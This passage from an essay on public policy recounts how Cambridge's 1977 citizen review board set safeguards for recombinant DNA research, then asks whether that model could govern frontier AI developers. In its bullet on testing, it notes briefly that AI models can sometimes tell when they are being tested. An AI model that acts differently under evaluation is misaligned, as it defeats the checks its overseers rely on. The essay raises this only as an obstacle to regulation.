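In January 1977 the board unanimously recommended letting the research go ahead with safeguards beyond those the NIH required. The council made these safeguards law in February. Laboratories had to train their staff, check their bacteria for contamination, monitor whether any escaped, and admit a community representative to their safety committees. The city banned experiments in the highest risk category.

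Wald and Ptashne still disagreed, but the board had learned enough to set conditions that the council could adopt. The change was modest, because Harvard would have had to follow the NIH rules anyway. The hearings added about seven months of delay, some extra precautions and a permanent role for the city.

Observer goes further and credits the clear rules with attracting the biotechnology industry to Cambridge. The rules may have helped, since companies like to know what the law will be. But companies also wanted to be near Harvard and MIT, and we can't tell from a single city which reason mattered more.

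#### Would it work for AI?

Part of the Cambridge case applies well to AI. By listening to experts challenge each other, ordinary people learned enough about a difficult subject to write sensible rules. The plan also became public while Harvard could still change it, which is the main thing supporters of disclosing AI plans ask for.

Other conditions were more favourable than they are for AI:

- **Money.** When the scientists met at Asilomar, no recombinant DNA industry existed. Genentech, the company that pioneered it, began in 1976. A frontier developer that paused for seven months could lose customers and staff worth billions of dollars.
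- **Testing.** Researchers could check whether weakened bacteria survived outside the laboratory, and the answer stayed true for that strain. By the end of the 1970s, such evidence had persuaded the NIH to start relaxing its rules. AI models change every few months and can sometimes tell when someone is testing them.
- **Rivals.** A biologist who waited risked losing credit for a discovery. American officials fear that a delay in AI would give China a strategic advantage.
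- **Authority.** Cambridge could regulate a laboratory inside the city. A city can refuse permission for a data centre, but the company can train the same model somewhere else.

AI is easier to oversee than gene splicing in one respect, because a regulator with the right powers would only have to watch the few companies that can build frontier models, while hundreds of laboratories could splice genes. California comes closest to the authority Cambridge had, because several of these companies have their headquarters there. If the legislature adopts the November recommendations, a review board on the Cambridge model could question a developer and its critics before officials set a cap on recursive self-improvement.
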